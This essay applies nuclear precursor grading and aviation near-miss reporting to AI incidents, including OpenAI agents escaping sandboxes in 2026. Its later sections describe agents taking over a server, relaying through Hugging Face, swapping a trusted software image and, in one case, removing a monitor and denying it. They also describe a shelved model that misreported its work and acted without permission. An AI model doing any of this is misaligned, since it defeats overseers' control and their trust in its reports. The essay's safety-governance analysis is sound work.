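An analyst can often dismiss a case with a short worst-case calculation. Otherwise, the analyst uses an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. Each path through the tree ends in either a safe reactor or a damaged core. The tree for the 1977 event branches on whether the reactor shut down, whether backup water reached the steam generators, whether the relief valve opened and closed again, whether emergency water was available, and whether an operator closed the block valve.

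The analyst then changes the probabilities in the tree to match what happened. The fault that started the event gets a probability of 1 because it occurred, and any barrier that failed gets a failure probability of 1. Barriers that worked, or that the event never tested, keep their usual chance of failing, so a good outcome doesn't count as proof that they were certain to hold. The analyst also estimates the chance that staff would have repaired a failure or found a way around it in time.

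Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding up all the paths that end in damage gives the *conditional accident probability*. This is the chance that an observed event would have gone on to a full accident, given the barriers that remained. The NRC's version is the conditional core damage probability. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the thresholds, and the NRC's related color ratings use the same scale:

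| Chance of core damage | Color rating | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Green | Not a precursor |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White | Precursor |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Red | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Red | Significant precursor |

The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. In 1999 its goal was to have no more than one a year, according to NRC (1999).

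The threshold for an event that starts with a sudden fault can be higher than one in a million. The NRC calculates the chance of core damage if that plant lost its normal means of removing heat and could not restore it. If that chance is above one in a million, it becomes the threshold. When a transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024, the analyst calculated a 6 in a million chance of core damage. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

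### When nothing happened at all

Many precursors involve a piece of equipment that would have failed if anyone had needed it, although nobody did. For these the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In simplified form,

increase = (yearly chance of damage with the fault − normal yearly chance) × years the fault lasted.

Suppose a broken pump raises a plant's yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the pump stays broken for three months, it adds about 1 in 44,000 to the chance of core damage, well above the threshold. If staff fix it in four minutes, it adds less than one in a billion.

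Two cases from 2024 show the difference. At the Catawba plant, a failed ventilation control left an emergency generator unreliable for 274 days, so the case counted as a precursor. At Watts Bar, an operator wrongly closed a valve on one cooling system while the other was out of service for maintenance, leaving the plant with neither until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later. The NRC rated that mistake as having very low significance, although it would sound worse than the Catawba failure if described only by what stopped working.

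In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid in leaking reactor water had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. At one spot, only a thin inner lining of stainless steel was holding back the pressure. There had been no emergency, so accident records would have shown nothing unusual that year. The NRC estimated that the plant's condition carried a 6 in 1,000 risk of core damage, or about 1 in 170.

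Analysts also included in that score the possibility that, if the lid had burst, debris would have clogged the intake for recirculating the emergency cooling water and the pumps would have deteriorated while using that water. The leak could therefore have disabled some of the equipment meant to deal with it.

### Three barriers and a shared cause

Suppose a fault causes an accident only if three barriers all fail, and their failure rates in tests are 10%, 5% and 2%. In an actual event, the first barrier fails and the other two hold.

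| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier has failed yet | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The first barrier has failed | 1 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The first has failed, and a shared cause disables the other two 5% of the time | About 1 × 0.05 | About 1 in 20 |

Losing the first barrier makes an accident ten times as likely. The shared cause multiplies that likelihood by about 50, and separate tests of each barrier could miss it. For example, engineers might test two pumps on different days and find both reliable, without noticing that both draw water through the same filter. Even if the tested rates include every cause of failure, the chance of an accident depends on whether the barriers fail together. If the second barrier fails whenever the third does, that chance is 2%.

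Clogged filters have done this in real plants. In 1974, operators at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin found the filter for two backup pumps 95% blocked and the filters for the other backup pumps partly blocked. The NRC later scored the event at 3 in 100. It gave the same score to a similar case at the Kewaunee plant in 1975, where resin beads from the water treatment system had clogged the filters for all three backup pumps.

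People can also be a shared cause of failure. The Three Mile Island plant seemed to have two separate defenses against losing water, because an operator could close the block valve and the emergency pumps could replace the lost water. But both depended on operators understanding that the reactor was losing water, and a misleading gauge reading made them think it had too much. An analyst who treated the two defenses as independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

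The NRC gave the 1977 Davis-Besse event now remembered as the warning a score of 1 in 1,000, just enough to make it a significant precursor. Other events scored higher. In April 1978, at the Three Mile Island reactor that was later damaged, valves on the steam side failed to close at the correct pressure and the reactor cooled too fast. That event scored 6 in 1,000. In December 1977, staff at Davis-Besse found both backup feedwater pumps out of order, and that scored 30 in 1,000. A score measures how close one event came to an accident, so it won't necessarily pick out the event with the most important lesson. The score for the event remembered as the warning did not capture one engineer's insight that operators everywhere might misread the gauge.

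Operators later acted on the lesson. In February 1980, less than a year after Three Mile Island, an instrument failure at the Crystal River plant in Florida made the relief valve open and stay open. About 70% of the affected instruments were unreliable, and the operator decided he did not know enough to justify turning off the emergency pumps. Some 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core was undamaged. This supports the argument that studying failures makes a technology safer, though the lesson spread only after a partial meltdown.

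### Checking the scores against accidents

If the scores are accurate, adding them up should give roughly the number of accidents to expect. The NRC's list of significant precursors makes this easy to try, leaving out Three Mile Island because it was an actual accident:

| Years | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1979 | 29 | 0.95 | 1 |
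| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2000 to mid-2024 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 |

The scores for 1974 to 1979 add up to 0.95, which implies about one accident, and there was one, at Three Mile Island. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because analysts calculated the scores after that accident and one accident can't confirm a rate. Two events also account for 0.7 of the total. In 1975 an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in 10. In 1978 false instrument readings at Rancho Seco in California kept operators from promptly restoring water to the steam generators, an event that scored 3 in 10.

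Risk is similarly uneven across more recent events. Hunter reports 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Eliminating the 37 mildest would have halved the count but reduced the risk by much less than half. A count of incidents that ignores severity can therefore overstate or understate risk.

The fall since the 1970s partly reflects safer plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered many changes to equipment and operating procedures. The estimated chance of severe core damage fell about 14-fold, from 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor per year for 1969 to 1979 to 0.16 in 1,000 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison credits this partly to more reliable systems and added protection. But Sattison also warns against inferring overall trends from the program's reports, because the NRC has repeatedly changed its models and its rules for choosing events.

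The NRC also uses its scores to judge its own work. Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade to 2024 and concluded that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. This is a better-founded version of the claim that contained failures show safeguards working, because analysts had estimated how near each event came to an accident. But with about seven precursors a year, a moderate increase could easily go undetected. Hunter notes that emergency generators were involved in 16 precursors in the latest three years, which ties the program's record. That increase was not statistically significant over the decade, but it deserves attention.

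### TWA flight 514 and confidential reporting

The right people have to hear about an event before they can learn from it. On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in bad weather. The crew misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making a similar mistake on the same approach. The crew reported it, and United warned its own pilots. But airlines had no system for sharing such warnings with one another, so the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

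In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program for the whole industry. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA also punishes pilots. NASA took over the reports in 1976 as a neutral party, under what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Tamuz describes in detail. Reporting is voluntary, and the system removes the names of people and airlines. A pilot who reports a possible violation can still face action from the FAA, but will not lose the right to fly. The system does not accept reports of accidents or deliberate violations.

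The analysts are mostly retired pilots and air traffic controllers. They flag urgent hazards first and look for patterns among the rest. After a crash, they search old reports for near accidents in similar conditions, and after a particularly worrying report, they look for others like it. Tamuz notes that they judge an event by what could have happened. One pilot, for example, reported seeing a shadow on the runway while accelerating for takeoff. It belonged to another aircraft landing immediately in front of him.

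This system did not entirely solve the problem. It can issue warnings and recommend changes, but it can't order them. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even while following at the required distance. The reports did not reach the right officials at the FAA, and nobody acted until several accidents had occurred.

Airlines have since added their own programs, which can act on the reports they receive. At American Airlines, a joint committee of the company, its pilots' union and the FAA reviews reports and can change training and procedures. An airline can act on a report faster than a national body, but it may dismiss a strange event as a fluke because it doesn't know that other airlines have seen the same thing. The national system removes airlines' names, which protects its sources but also prevents it from tracing a problem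 to one airline's procedures. British Airways built a system for its own use that other airlines later adopted, which let them pool their data while keeping the power to act on it.

Nuclear power requires reports, while aviation gets many of its reports by promising leniency. Both approaches make sense because an inspector can see that a pump is broken, but often only the crew knows that it misunderstood a clearance, and a crew that expects punishment can keep quiet. Both industries partly separate learning from blame. The precursor program scores equipment failures even when the plant did nothing wrong, and when the NRC moved the program to its research office in 1998, its commissioners insisted that it remain independent of the staff who license reactors.

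### Event risk classification

Airlines receive far too many reports to build an event tree for each. Around 2010, a working group of airline safety specialists developed a quicker method called *event risk classification*. A safety analyst answers two questions about each event:

1. If the event had turned into an accident, what is the most credible outcome?
2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

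For the first question, the analyst chooses among a catastrophic accident, a major accident, minor injuries or damage, and no accident at all. For the second, the analyst rates the remaining barriers as effective, limited, minimal or not effective. Each combination has a place on a grid, which shows how urgently the airline should look into the event. The actual harm doesn't affect the grade, as these invented cases show:

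| Event | Actual harm | Credible accident | Remaining barriers | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crew descends too early in cloud and passes just above a ridge | None | Crash that kills everyone | Almost none | High |
| A crew climbs past its assigned altitude, and the controller corrects it well before another aircraft is near | None | Midair collision | Effective: the controller and collision alarms | Middle |
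| A baggage cart dents a parked aircraft, and staff report it at once | Repair bill | Minor damage | Effective: inspection before flight | Low |

The early descent carried more risk, even though the passengers may never have known about it, but an airline that ranked these events by cost would investigate the baggage cart first.

The word "credible" keeps the method from treating every mishap as a potential catastrophe. Someone could invent a chain of events leading from a spilled coffee to a crash, but that wouldn't help decide what to investigate. The analyst has to ask what would probably have happened if the event had escalated in a way that fits the known facts. Two analysts may reasonably disagree about the answer, and one who wants to protect a colleague could rate a weak barrier as effective.

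Crews and controllers sometimes prevent an accident by doing something no procedure required. If a pilot happened to look out of the window at the right moment, the analyst should not count this as an effective barrier, because the next pilot may be looking at the instruments. Likewise, when the NRC includes operator recovery in an event tree, it estimates the chance that the recovery would succeed instead of assuming success because it worked once.

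### Limits of the grades

A grade can be incomplete if the plant model behind it leaves out a risk. Most of the NRC's plant models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, though the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry showed how dangerous a fire can be. Analysts estimate those risks separately, sometimes from studies done in the 1990s. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and high winds by 2020.

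Some events did not fit the models. In 1990 the program found 28 precursors and listed another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze or that it had too little information about. A safety team that reported only the 28 scored events would have left out almost two-thirds of the events it was concerned about. By 1997 there were no events that the program could not analyze.

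Barriers that depend on each other are the hardest to model. Analysts can include a shared filter once they know about it, and the NRC wants its modelers to learn about such interactions from the program. But analysts can't include a connection that nobody has found. Analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time. If one generator was unreliable for a month and staff took the other out for maintenance during five of those days, the plant may briefly have had no working generator. Analysts normally search reports from no more than one year before an event, so they could miss an older fault.

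Even compulsory reporting has gaps. Plants don't usually have to report the failure of one of several parallel pumps or generators, since the others can do its job. That is reasonable for a single failure, but two unreported failures could overlap. The NRC partly makes up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to its own staff. An inspection revealed 2024's tenth precursor, a generator that failed a test at Waterford, for which the plant had not filed an event report.

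Scoring events also takes time. The NRC skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones, and did not finish analyzing them until 1997. It now publishes results every year, and released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. For the most serious cases, analysts from three NRC programs work together to produce an estimate quickly.

Finally, a grade refers to one kind of accident, which an analyst has to specify before calculating how close an event came to it. The precursor program measures the chance of damage to a reactor core, so the NRC leaves Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged, off its list of near misses. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, an entry in a chemical engineers' database of lessons from accidents, classifies it as a near miss because it caused no deaths or injuries, even though it cost about $973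 million in 2012 dollars. The two classifications are consistent because the NRC defines the accident as core damage, while Marsh defines it as harm to people.

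## Grading an AI near miss and deciding whether a safeguard earned the credit

Grading an AI near miss also requires first naming the accident that could have happened. For the server outage that OpenAI's agents caused late on July 4, 2026, a sensible choice is an agent breaking into another organization's computers. That happened a week later, but a fair grade can use only what people at OpenAI knew on July 6, when the rebuilt server was running and the hacking tests had not yet resumed.

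### The outage under the two aviation questions

An airline's analyst would ask what accident the event could credibly have become and how effective the remaining barriers were. Two careful analysts at OpenAI could have reached opposite grades, depending on which records they had read:

| | Read only the records of July 5 and 6 | Also read what staff had seen in May and June |
|---|---|---|
| Credible accident | Another day or two without the server | A break-in at an outside organization, since agents had taken over a server and some had reached the internet |
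| Remaining barriers | Effective: staff had closed the flaw, and the alarm had worked | Minimal: the server could still reach the internet, and staff had let a run continue after a confirmed alarm |
| Urgency | Low | High |

The leaders responsible for the response were closer to the first analyst, because nobody had told them about the agents' message board or why it mattered. The method would have helped OpenAI only if someone had first collected the records of May and June.

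A break-in in which data is stolen counts as a major accident, not a catastrophic one. An analyst could imagine agents shutting down a hospital, but OpenAI's staff had seen nothing to suggest this, so it wasn't yet a credible accident.

### A simple event tree

An event tree for the restart needs at least four steps between the rebuilt server and a break-in. The percentages here are illustrative guesses, each with a low and a high end:

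| Step toward a break-in | Illustrative chance | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| An agent looks for a way out of its sandbox | 90–100% | Nobody had changed the impossible tasks or the models |
| Agents find another usable flaw in the server | 20–80% | They had used two since late May, but staff had just blocked the known routes |
| Staff don't stop the run in time | 40–90% | On June 27, staff had let a run continue |
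| An agent on the internet breaks into an outside organization | 10–50% | No earlier escape at OpenAI had led to a known break-in |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 0.72%, or about 1 in 140, and multiplying the high ends gives 36%, or about 1 in 3. Both are far above the 1 in 1,000 at which the NRC calls an event a significant precursor. But the NRC's threshold is for reactor core damage and the accident here is a data breach, so a developer would need its own thresholds for each kind of accident.

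The low end for the third step has some support. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitors probably missed a larger share, since the analysis could not count incidents that nobody noticed. But these incidents were ordinary faults, and staff also have to act on an alarm after it goes off.

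Multiplying the probabilities treats the steps as independent, but the repair and the response to alarms both depended on someone in charge knowing that agents were cooperating to get out. Suppose there was a 20% chance that both would fail because no one in charge knew. At the low end, the chance that both fail rises from 8% to about 26%, and the chance of a break-in rises from 1 in 140 to about 1 in 40.

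### The missing inputs

The ranges are wide because OpenAI has not published four things that an analyst would need.

One is a list of accident paths. OpenAI has described the path its agents took but not the others they could have taken, and the tree has only one route out, through the package server. On May 26, other agents had set up a relay on Hugging Face through a separate web cache that gave some runs controlled access to web pages. OpenAI now also names cloud infrastructure and private network links as possible ways around its network restrictions. A full tree would have a branch for each of these, and every added branch raises the total.

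An analyst would also need the failure rate of each barrier. Nobody seems to have measured how often OpenAI's staff stop a run after a genuine alarm, although a few unannounced drills would give a first estimate. The last step can be measured too, and OpenAI later measured how often its models went after decoy targets. Going after a target is easier than breaking in, so this measurement is rough, but it is better than a guess between 10% and 50%.

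The other two inputs are the number of attempts the environment blocked and the total number of attempts. The three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server are consistent with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). OpenAI mentions a few other failures, such as a connection that network controls refused on July 9 before the agent found a way around them. But these failures appear in an account of agents that succeeded, and the company has not published how often its controls blocked agents.

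Some near misses involve no failed attempt that an analyst could count. Starting on July 9, an agent replaced a trusted software image in the package server's storage with one that it controlled. Any target machine that started up from that image would have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. To grade this as the NRC grades a broken pump, an analyst would need to know how long the false image was in place and how likely a machine was to load it each day. If the daily chance were 5% and the image stayed in place for 11 days, there would be a 43% chance that at least one machine loaded it.

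### What the reporting rules would supply

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but mostly after someone has been hurt. Sidhu and colleagues compare the two main laws:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
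| Deadline | Two days for infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Near misses | Almost none | Only through the deception clause |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

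The July outage hurt nobody, so probably only California's deception clause could have applied to it. That clause excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on OpenAI's own server, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. Even the Hugging Face breach would not meet the clause on loss of control, because it caused no death or injury. The agent that removed its own monitor in October and then denied it fits the deception clause better, if its behavior showed a higher catastrophic risk.

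Incident reports under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could supply part of an accident path. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the code's third draft asked developers to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyze the root cause. But the EU had not explained how to do that analysis or what information to use.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better triggers would catch more incidents. It set out eight criteria, drawing on rules from public health, finance and AI law, and applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination and two for an alert, while the other three did not qualify for a response. One alert concerned an agent platform that had exposed its database. The actual harm was rated 2 to 3 on a scale where 5 is catastrophic,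 but the potential harm was rated 4 to 5, and only a criterion for near misses caught it. The criteria still excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the paper itself classifies as a near miss.

Two of the eight criteria would have mattered at OpenAI. One triggers a report as soon as a developer loses control of its system, even if no harm has followed, much as a single case of smallpox triggers a report to the World Health Organization. Agents made themselves administrators of OpenAI's server on June 26, which arguably qualifies. The other treats incidents with a common root cause as one cluster, as European financial regulators already do. Someone applying it would have assessed the May sighting, the June alarm and the July crash together, and so would have had the second analyst's information.

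Near-miss reporting also needs people who are willing to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems manage both to learn from events and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. Its model is the aviation reporting system that NASA runs without any power over airlines. For AI, this suggests sending reports of harm to a regulator and reports of near misses to a body that can't punish anyone. Analysts would still need to know what share of events gets reported. In the longer 2025 version, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, so analysts can correct for the rest. Nobody has a comparable figure for escaping agents. Sidhu and colleagues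 found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, and note that experts haven't settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several.

Reports also need enough detail to analyze. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep an agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about its tools, and to give investigators access to them. Their framework sorts causes into features of the system, features of its situation and errors in the agent's reasoning. The July outage had all three: training had rewarded persistence, the task was impossible, and agents treated a shared server as an acceptable target. An investigator who looked only at the reasoning error would recommend better instructions and leave the impossible tasks in place.

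METR proposes going further, according to The Decoder. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious ones. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training had encouraged the behavior, and whether the planned fix would address the cause. They could interview staff, rerun the models in similar situations, and in some cases remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower one sooner. In May 2026 it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so a developer would have to choose which ones merit a full investigation and could use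 grades to help decide.

| Missing input | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Accident paths | The EU code's chain of events, reports of near misses, and investigations like those METR proposes |
| Barrier failure rates | Developers' own drills, and tests with safeguards off and on |
| Blocked attempts | The activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep, if those include refused actions |
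| Total runs and attempts | Developers' own counts |

None of the legal rules, as these studies describe them, would require a developer to publish the last two. A legislature could add that requirement without much burden on developers, since a company that runs its own sandboxes can count the runs it starts.

### Six tests of a safeguard success

A grade measures how close an event came to an accident. Whether a safeguard deserves credit for the good outcome is a separate judgment. Six questions make the definition of a safeguard success checkable:

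1. Did the developer name the safeguard, and say what it should stop, before the event?
2. Did the safeguard act, and act early enough?
3. Did other barriers remain that wouldn't have failed for the same reason?
4. Does the safeguard hold against a stronger model and a variant of the fault?
5. Has the same cause stayed away since?
6. Has an outsider checked the answers?

Before each risky test, a developer can write down what each safeguard should stop and what record it will leave when it does. This keeps the company from later crediting whatever happened to end the event. For example, OpenAI's staff found the June takeover on July 5 because an alarm reported that the server had stopped working. The alarm worked as intended, but it wasn't meant to detect intruders.

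How early is early enough depends on the speed of the agent:

margin = time the agent needs to do harm − (time to detect + time to stop).

OpenAI reports that its agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. When an alarm went off on July 19, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. With that response time, an alarm would have had to come within about seven and a half hours of the first command to prevent the wider access. A faster agent could eliminate that margin even if staff responded just as quickly.

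Asking whether other barriers remained distinguishes a safe system from one that was lucky. If the last barrier holds after all the others have failed, it has prevented an accident, but the system has no backup left. After the breach, OpenAI concluded that no single control should be assumed to be robust, and that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls. Developers can check independence by asking which single fault would disable both a safeguard and its backup. For a monitoring model and the agent it watches, one such fault might be a mistake that both learned in training.

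Testing the safeguard against a stronger model and a variant of the fault creates the "somewhat worse conditions" in the definition. Somebody who didn't design the safeguard should choose the variant, because a designer will tend to pick one the safeguard can handle. The stronger model matters because defenses that stop one model every time can fail every time against its successor, as AISI found with its hardest simulated network.

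How much a developer learns about whether the cause has stayed away depends on how many runs it does rather than how many weeks pass. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that a fault that used to appear once in 1,000 has become rarer, so a developer that pauses for two weeks and runs little has learned almost nothing about recurrence. It also has to look for the cause as well as the symptom, since a repair like OpenAI's in July can close one flaw and leave agents looking for another.

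The outside check exists because every other answer comes from a company that would like the answer to be yes, but the outsiders have to be independent in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that companies still largely decide what the evaluators can see and publish. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Readers need to know what the evaluators were not allowed to examine before they can rely on their findings.

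### Four cases

Two of the four cases worth testing are the July outage and AISI's July 28 test, in which an alarm led staff to end every run within an hour. The other two are from September.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got around a filter on internet addresses and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert came much sooner than in July, but OpenAI's August plan aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes and expected them to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 that the alert was false. If that rule covered this alert, staff stopped the run about an hour and a half late.

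The best candidate for a safeguard success is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved eight days later. OpenAI had planned to release it within days or weeks. It was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse on two safety evaluations. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up when a task gets hard. Training had evidently done more to stop the model from giving up than to keep it within its limits. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

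| Test | Outage, July 4–5 | AISI's alarm, July 28 | Training run, September 20 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named beforehand | No: the alarm reported a crash | Partly: a general alarm for unusual traffic | Yes: the August plan described the monitoring | Yes: OpenAI had promised in 2025 to let bad behavior block a launch |
| Acted early | No: nine days after the takeover | No: an outsider had already refused the malicious code | Partly: quick alert, slow stop | Yes: before any customer had the model |
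| Other barriers remained | Few | Unclear | Unclear | Probably: production safeguards would still have applied |
| Holds against a stronger model and a variant | No: agents got out again within two days | Untested | Partly: OpenAI's test agents later escaped, but its monitors apparently saw them | Unclear: the next model recognized tests more often |
| Cause stayed away | No | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful: the next model was also less complete in reporting its work |
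| Outsider checked | No: the review excluded the response | Not the alarm | No public check | No |
| Verdict | Not a success | Narrow escape, good response | Some credit to the monitor, none to the filter | Likely success, unconfirmed |

OpenAI's release tests led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model had improved in other respects. Its tests had failed to stop the release of GPT-4o in April 2025. A company needs this kind of evidence to show that a repair fixed more than the fault that prompted it.

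The verdict is provisional. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report in *The Wall Street Journal* did not identify the two evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how large the drop was or whether OpenAI had set the passing score in advance. The model might also have done little harm in use, in which case the tests stopped a launch that didn't need stopping. And OpenAI made the decision during a scandal about its agents, a day before its developer conference, so the tests would deserve more credit if they had blocked a launch without that public scrutiny.

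The shelving is also little evidence of safety inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published on September 3, describes a separate alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra had already passed that evaluation. If it had, the earlier evaluation let through a model that the later ones rejected.

### Could any safeguard pass?

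The example below shows what passing all six tests looks like. Without such an example, a developer could fairly complain that no real incident will ever pass, so critics can dismiss every success in advance.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor stops 99% of escapes in time. It tests the monitor on 300 staged escapes that succeed when the monitor is off, a third of them written by outsiders. If the monitor stops all 300, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, and the claim stands. If it misses one, the limit is about 1.6%, which still supports a claim of 98%. If it misses 30, the claim is false. Now suppose the monitor passes this test, and a real agent later tries to escape. The monitor alerts staff, who end the run before the agent reaches anyone. If a replay without the monitor shows that the agent would have got out, and the monitor also catches the next model when it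 tries a different route, the safeguard worked and the developer should say so publicly.

Anthropic did part of this when it measured how many attacks got through with its jailbreak classifiers on and with them off. An outsider later found a universal jailbreak, but the company could still use those measurements to state what the classifiers had achieved.

A company can take some credit before it has all six answers. It can usually answer the first three questions within days, but the others may take months, so it could announce a provisional success and list what remains to be tested. It can also credit one safeguard at a time. In the September training run, the monitor earned some credit for its quick alert even though the filter had failed. That credit should apply only to the monitor's handling of that kind of escape, not to the company's safety practice as a whole.

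### Is a grade for a rare event false precision?

The opposite objection is that a tree full of guesses only looks scientific. The low and high illustrative chances for July differ by a factor of 50, and two analysts might disagree on the facts, as the two readers in Bouke's audit often did. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they lack the decades of data that nuclear analysts have on pumps and valves.

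Much of this is right, and it is a reason to publish ranges and coarse categories instead of single figures. But the factor of 50 exaggerates the uncertainty, because it was calculated as if every guess were too low or every guess too high. If the errors in the four steps are independent, a fairer range is about 1 in 60 to 1 in 6. A shared cause like the one in July would widen the range again.

But refusing to grade a near miss doesn't avoid guessing at the risk. When OpenAI approved the restart on July 7, it acted as though the chance of a serious escape was acceptably small, and nobody outside the company can see what estimate, if any, it used. Without an explicit estimate, people tend to rely on experience. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) hypothesize in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that repeated good experiences with an AI system can raise people's reliance on it faster than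 the evidence warrants, while severe failures may be too rare to correct this. They haven't measured the effect, but it fits what happened to NASA's managers.

A wide range can also be enough to decide. If OpenAI had accepted at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in, every figure from 1 in 140 to 1 in 3 would have been too high to resume the tests without first disconnecting the server from the internet. If it had accepted up to 1 in 10, the decision would have depended on the true figure. The ranges are widest for the chance that an agent on the internet would break in somewhere and the chance that the rebuilt server had another flaw. OpenAI could have narrowed the second within days by letting agents attack a copy of the server disconnected from the internet.
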